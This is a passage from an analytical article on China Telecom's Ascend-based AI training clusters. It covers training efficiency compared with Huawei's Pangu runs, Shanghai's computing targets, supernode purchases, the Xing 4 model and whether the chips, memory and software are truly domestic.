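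Monitoring programs and other background tasks were competing with training for the ordinary processors in each server, which prepare data and send instructions to the NPUs. The engineers also reserved some processor cores for training and moved the other tasks elsewhere. Throughput rose by 1 to 2 per cent in small tests and by 10 to 15 per cent in large ones, probably because all the cards wait for the slowest, and a larger cluster is more likely to contain a delayed server at any moment. China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab later found the same pattern with newer chips, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026).

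Rearranging the traffic between experts added about 15 per cent. In the original method, every card exchanged data directly with every other card in its group, including those in other servers. In the new one, servers first share data over the slower network, each server keeps only what its own experts need, and its cards then complete the exchange over the fast internal links. Liu and colleagues also gained about 10 per cent from better pipeline scheduling and 3 to 5 per cent from changing how servers manage memory access.

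These percentages cannot be added together because the engineers measured the changes separately, in some cases on clusters of different sizes, and the gains may overlap. For instance, a chip that receives its instructions faster has less idle time for another improvement to remove.

The efficiency of the training is also unclear, because Liu and colleagues refer to high MFU but give no value. MindSpore reported that tuning raised the MFU of TeleChat3-105B by nearly 14 percentage points, but did not give the starting or final level. Liu and colleagues also do not name the site, so their results may not come from Lingang, though they show what engineers could achieve with this generation of Ascend chips.

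### Comparison with other training runs

The closest comparison for TeleChat2 is Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a report on a dense 135-billion-parameter model. Huawei trained it on 8,192 Ascend NPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each, eight to a server, and 200-gigabit links between servers. It also divided the model into eight pipeline stages and split each layer among eight cards. Despite these similarities, Huawei's model reached an MFU of about 43 per cent before the final round of tuning and over 52 per cent afterwards, compared with 34.1 per cent for TeleChat2.

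Pipeline scheduling may explain much of the first difference. Huawei gave each card six groups of layers, where TeleAI used three, and fed in more micro-batches per copy. This cut idle time from 30.45 to 6.8 per cent of the total. If TeleAI had achieved 6.8 per cent and nothing else had changed, its MFU would have been about 41 per cent. The actual gain would probably have been smaller, since TeleAI gained little when it reduced idle time at 6,144 cards. Huawei raised its MFU from 43 to 52 per cent mainly by combining calculations and communication into fewer, larger operations.

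Some of the gap could also come from differences in how the teams calculated MFU. Neither team states the peak speed it used, and the same training speed gives an MFU of 34 per cent if the peak is 354 trillion operations per second but 41 per cent if it is 295 trillion. Even so, Huawei's result suggests that software limited TeleChat2's training speed at least as much as the chips did.

Mixture-of-experts models generally achieve lower utilization because they do less arithmetic for each byte they move. Huawei reached an MFU of 30.0 per cent with a 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 NPUs, according to *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). Tuning had improved MFU by 58.7 per cent, which implies that it began at about 19 per cent. Better use of the servers' CPUs was again among the larger gains, so the delays TeleAI found were not unique to its cluster.

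MFU does not show which chip is faster, because it compares each chip with its own peak. The Beam model reached 21 per cent on Nvidia B300s, and TeleChat2 reached 34.1 per cent on Ascend 910Bs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* uses a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second for each B300, so 21 per cent is about 470 trillion useful operations per second. An Ascend 910B at 34.1 per cent delivers 100 to 136 trillion, depending on its true peak. The B300, which is several years newer, therefore did about 3.5 to 4.7 times as much useful work per second.

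## Its place in China's effort to train AI on domestic chips

The Lingang pool was one of China's first large clusters of domestic chips. Shanghai and China Telecom have both planned to build many times its computing power, and China Telecom has since trained large models on Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C. The pool still matters as an early and unusually well-documented trial of hardware that Chinese operators later bought in much larger numbers.

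### Shanghai's targets

Chinese officials measure AI capacity in EFLOPS, or 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. In March 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization set the city a target of 200 EFLOPS by 2027, with more than 70 per cent of it "self-controlled" (自主可控). *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027 年）* (2025), which contains the target, does not define the term. Taken literally, it is stricter than "domestic", because a Chinese-designed chip made in a foreign factory is not fully under Chinese control.

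Shanghai had just over 120 EFLOPS of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to the Lin-gang Special Area Administration's *Lin-gang powers Shanghai's push to become computing hub*, so it had two years to add about 80 more. The self-controlled part of the target would be 140 EFLOPS, more than the city's entire capacity then. To encourage demand, the commission promised subsidies for companies that buy computing through the city's scheduling system.

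Lingang provides about a third of Shanghai's computing capacity. Lingang's capacity grew from 3 EFLOPS in early 2023 to more than 40 in early 2026, across eight large centres. China Telecom did not publish a total for its own cluster, but 10,000 cards at 295 to 400 trillion operations per second each come to about 3 to 4 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision. That is at least as much as all of Lingang had in early 2023, but 7 to 10 per cent of what it had three years later. It roughly equals the nominal peak of 3,000 to 4,000 Nvidia H100s.

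These shares are rough because the official totals don't specify a numerical precision, and chips work faster with shorter numbers. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists the peak speed of Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR as 486 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 919 trillion with 8-bit numbers and 1,784 trillion with 4-bit numbers. An operator with such chips could nearly quadruple its reported EFLOPS by counting 4-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones.

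National figures have the same problem. *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, gives the industry ministry's 2025 target for AI computing as 105 EFLOPS. *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the ministry counted over 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that year. China built a great deal of computing capacity, but the fifteenfold overshoot probably also reflects a change in how the ministry counted.

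China Telecom is expanding in Lingang too. The second phase of its park has a planned capacity of 290 megawatts, according to the Lin-gang Special Area. If each card draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling, the existing pool needs about 10 megawatts, and the second phase could power 29 such pools. It will probably hold far fewer AI cards than that, because newer cards draw more power and the site will also house an international communications gateway and a national data centre. The Lin-gang Special Area Administration expects the site's main users to be in fields such as weather forecasting and aerospace.

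### Other clusters of domestic chips

According to the ministry, China had 42 clusters of the 10,000-card class at the end of 2025, but its count does not separate domestic chips from foreign ones. Some operators of the clusters most similar to Lingang's in size or purpose have published much more about them than others.

| Cluster | Date | Chip | Size | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
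| Lingang pool | Opened March 2024 | Ascend 910B (inferred) | About 10,000 cards | Technical reports on training speed and failures |
| Tianyi Cloud's Beijing pool | Running by July 2024 | Not disclosed | About 10,000 cards | Company statements |
| Shenzhen | Started March 2026 | Ascend 910C | 11 EFLOPS, over 10,000 cards | Press reports on capacity and failures |
| Shaoguan, Guangdong | Opened April 2026 | Alibaba's Zhenwu | Over 10,000 cards | Press reports on the network and early uses |
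| Sugon 8000 | Shown July 2026 | Domestic, maker not named | Can support over 100,000 cards | Press reports on scientific applications |

The Beijing pool most closely resembles the one in Lingang. In September 2024 Tianyi Cloud described both as single, fully liquid-cooled clusters of domestic chips. It also claimed, without giving a figure, that its software had made domestic chips about as efficient as the rest of the industry's.

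Shenzhen's cluster is newer and considerably more powerful. If each of the two dies in a 910C matches a 910B, the chip has a peak of 590 to 800 trillion operations per second, and reaching 11 EFLOPS would take about 14,000 to 19,000 chips. Either the cluster has well over 10,000 cards, or its builders calculated the total at a lower precision. Global Times also reports 0.3 failures per thousand devices per day in the city's smaller first phase. TeleChat2's pretraining had 184 failures, or about 0.23 per thousand cards per day if they all happened in the estimated 129-day run. The two rates are similar, although the sources may define failures differently.

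The Shaoguan cluster shows that China Telecom does not want to depend on Huawei alone. McNamee reports in *Alibaba and China Telecom launch 10,000-chip AI data centre using own chips* that China Telecom owns and operates the cluster, and that the partners plan to expand it to 100,000 cards. 勃潺, writing for the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu), reported a network delay of four microseconds and enough memory in one server to run large open models. The reported uses include a diagnostic assistant on trial in hospitals and renting out single cards by the hour. Neither requires the whole cluster to work on one job, which is the hard part of training a large model.

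Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, has designed the largest system. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) reports that more than 20 scientific applications have run on the full system. The phrase "capable of supporting" 100,000 cards describes a design limit, and the article does not give the number installed. These results are not comparable with TeleChat's, because simulations of materials or weather place different demands on a machine than language models do.

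### From servers to supernodes

Each of TeleAI's servers in Shanghai had fast links among its eight cards, but the Ethernet between servers was much slower. A supernode extends fast links across many servers, so dozens or hundreds of chips work as one unit. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips in 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 graphics processors in one rack, according to the research group Epoch AI.

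Connecting more chips with fast links gives engineers more freedom in how they divide a model, whereas TeleAI had to divide TeleChat2 and TeleChat3 to suit the slow network between servers. In China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026), a manager at Lenovo, which sells supernodes, put their advantage over traditional servers at more than 30 per cent but did not say for which kind of work.

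Chinese manufacturers also use supernodes to make up for weaker chips. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, acknowledged that a single Ascend chip lags behind Nvidia's but said that supernodes and clusters make Huawei's products competitive, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*. However, customers have to buy, power and maintain more chips to do the same amount of work.

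On 16 November 2026, China Telecom opened a tender for supernodes, covering an estimated 5,248 servers at a maximum price of 25.8 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *中国移动、中国电信相继启动大规模超节点集采 运营商加码智算投资* (2026). The investment website 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026) reports that the tender covers two types of equipment, for clusters of up to 256 and up to 1,024 cards, and that suppliers will deliver to several sites. Before delivery, suppliers must pass a performance test on an assembled cluster at their own expense. Bids close on 7 December.

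The published accounts don't include the number of cards, but it can be estimated from a purchase by China Mobile, a rival operator. China Mobile ordered 20,480 supernode cards, with switches and storage, for 11.6 to 11.7 billion yuan, or about 570,000 yuan per card, according to 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026). With eight cards per server, China Telecom would be buying about 42,000 cards for at most 614,000 yuan each, close to China Mobile's price. With sixteen per server, the maximum would be 307,000 yuan each. The estimate of 42,000 cards is therefore more likely, and it is about four times the size of the Lingang pool.

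The maximum price is 35 per cent of China Telecom's capital budget for 2026, which Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026) puts at 73 billion yuan. But the contract runs to the end of 2027, so the cost will not all fall in one year. China Mobile has started a second purchase, of 52,160 cards.

### Xing 4 and the move to the Ascend 910C

Supernodes helped China Telecom's engineers develop its newest models. *TeleChat to Xing4*, published in November 2026, describes the pretraining of a mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C cards. It uses about 17 billion parameters per token and can handle passages of up to a million tokens. China Telecom's Xingchen AGI Lab led the work, with Huawei and the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen.

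The lab designed the model to suit the chip. The 910C is strong at multiplying large matrices but relatively weak at other calculations and at moving data to and from memory. The engineers therefore chose 45 layers with large experts rather than 60 layers with smaller ones, which made training about 10 per cent faster.

They also removed the pipeline that had left TeleChat2's cards idle for part of every step. To save memory without a pipeline, each chip stores only slices of the layers. Just before a layer runs, the chips in a supernode gather its slices, then discard the copies once it has run. This repeated gathering would overload an ordinary network, but the fast links inside a supernode can handle the traffic. Only the combined adjustments to the parameters travel between supernodes.

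The engineers tested the change on 1,024 NPUs with passages of 262,144 tokens. A step took 36.4 seconds with a simple four-stage pipeline. Giving each card two groups of layers, the technique TeleAI had used for TeleChat2, reduced this to 34.2 seconds. Removing the pipeline reduced it to 31.8 seconds, a throughput gain of 14.5 per cent over the simple pipeline. The paper's abstract gives 16.1 per cent, a difference the lab does not explain.

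Much of the remaining improvement came from eliminating repeated work. Muon, the method that calculates the adjustments, needs each parameter matrix in one piece, and in a simple setup many chips repeat the same calculation on it. Assigning each matrix to a single chip shortened the step to 28.9 seconds. From there, keeping a better selection of intermediate results cut 2.0 seconds, and finishing an auxiliary attention calculation earlier cut 4.4 seconds. The engineers tested these two changes separately, so the savings may overlap.

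Reserving processor cores for training, as TeleAI had done for TeleChat3, raised throughput by 5 to 10 per cent on the full 8,192 cards and by 1 to 2 per cent on 512 cards. The lab gives no MFU for any of these runs, so it is unclear how close training came to the chips' peak performance. It also omits the number of training tokens and the length of the run.

The lab says the cards for this run came from a large production cluster but does not name the site, and the Lingang pool opened before Huawei was supplying the 910C, so the run should not be credited to Lingang. Xing-4.1 should not be credited to Lingang either. China Telecom's chairman said in December 2026 that it had been trained on a 10,000-card cluster of 910C supernodes. He said it ranked among the best Chinese general models for coding and agentic tasks, according to IT之家, whose article names neither the site nor the evaluations.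 The lab is also training Xing 4 models with around a trillion parameters.

### How self-sufficient the training was

In September 2024 TeleAI said that its two new models showed China had achieved "total self-sufficiency" in training language models, Silicon UK reported. The claim is largely true of the chips' design and much of the software, but doubtful for the chips' manufacture and almost certainly false for their memory.

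Huawei designed the Ascend 910B, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made at least some of the dies. The Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a TSMC-made 910B, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the analysis. Huawei and TSMC denied working together in recent years. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* noted that TSMC could have shipped the chips before September 2020, when it began to need a US licence to supply Huawei.

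Later evidence suggests that most of the dies probably did not come from old stock. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cited a Reuters report that Huawei had placed orders through Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. Sophgo denied any connection with Huawei. TrendForce also reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, had cited sources who said TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimated 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 910B chips and 1.05 million 910C chips, which use two dies each.

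Either estimate is hundreds of times what the Lingang pool needed. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, also made chips for Huawei. Nobody has published a teardown of a card from Lingang, so the pool could contain dies from TSMC, SMIC or both.

The case is stronger for memory. An unnamed industry insider said Huawei had previously paired the 910B with HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to a TechNews report relayed by TrendForce. Epoch AI writes that the Samsung memory in Huawei's stockpile was largely of this type, and that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, still produced very little HBM at the start of 2026. The pool opened almost two years before that, when Huawei had even less chance of getting Chinese HBM for 10,000 cards.

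The newer chip, the 910C, was no more independent of suppliers outside mainland China. TechInsights found TSMC dies and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The local newspaper report that Global Times cited still describes Shenzhen's 910C cluster as using "100 percent" domestic chips, which is defensible only if "domestic" refers to design.

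Chinese state media have rejected the broader charge that China depends on foreign chips. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026), an editorial about China Telecom's tender, calls it "absurd" to think that smuggled American chips could power an industry of this size. It cites a centre in Wuxi that runs 2,000 accelerators from the Chinese company Moore Threads at close to full capacity. This is a fair reply to the claim that China trains its models mainly on smuggled Nvidia hardware, but the editorial does not address the Taiwanese dies or Korean memory inside Huawei's products.

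The software comes closest to meeting TeleAI's claim. Huawei developed both MindSpore and CANN, the layer beneath it that translates a model's calculations into instructions for the chip. In a 2025 keynote, Huawei promised to open CANN's code for the 910B and 910C by the end of that year. Xing 4's engineers adapted a memory-saving method first developed for PyTorch, but export controls cannot block access to a method that is already published. However, Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and TeleAI's engineers needed Huawei's help to get their models running well.

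### Workable, but expensive and in short supply

There is now strong evidence that AI models can be trained on Chinese chips. China Telecom trained TeleChat2-115B on thousands of Ascend 910Bs, losing little efficiency as it added cards, and has since used 8,192 newer chips for a different kind of model. The operators have also spent tens of billions of yuan on supernodes, which would be odd if earlier clusters had failed. But state-owned companies buy domestic chips partly for political reasons, so their orders are weaker evidence than orders from a private company with a free choice would be.

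Cost is a more serious objection. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does about 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, although the two are about equal in memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth matters most when a finished model produces text, so Huawei's disadvantage is probably larger in training. The higher cost per calculation is easier to accept because China Telecom cannot count on being allowed to buy the B300.

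Chip supply limits how far other companies can follow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output. About 430,000 of them are 910Cs that depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. That supply is easily enough for a few clusters for state-owned operators, but training on domestic chips across the whole industry would be much harder.

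Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS argued that China could use its limited computing power less efficiently if telecom operators develop their own language models. Private firms have traditionally been much better at developing cloud-based services, according to the same MERICS article. China Telecom had 118.8 EFLOPS of computing capacity in mid-2026, with about 94 per cent in use, according to 中金在线. But that figure covers the whole company and does not show whether another developer would have made better models with the same cards.
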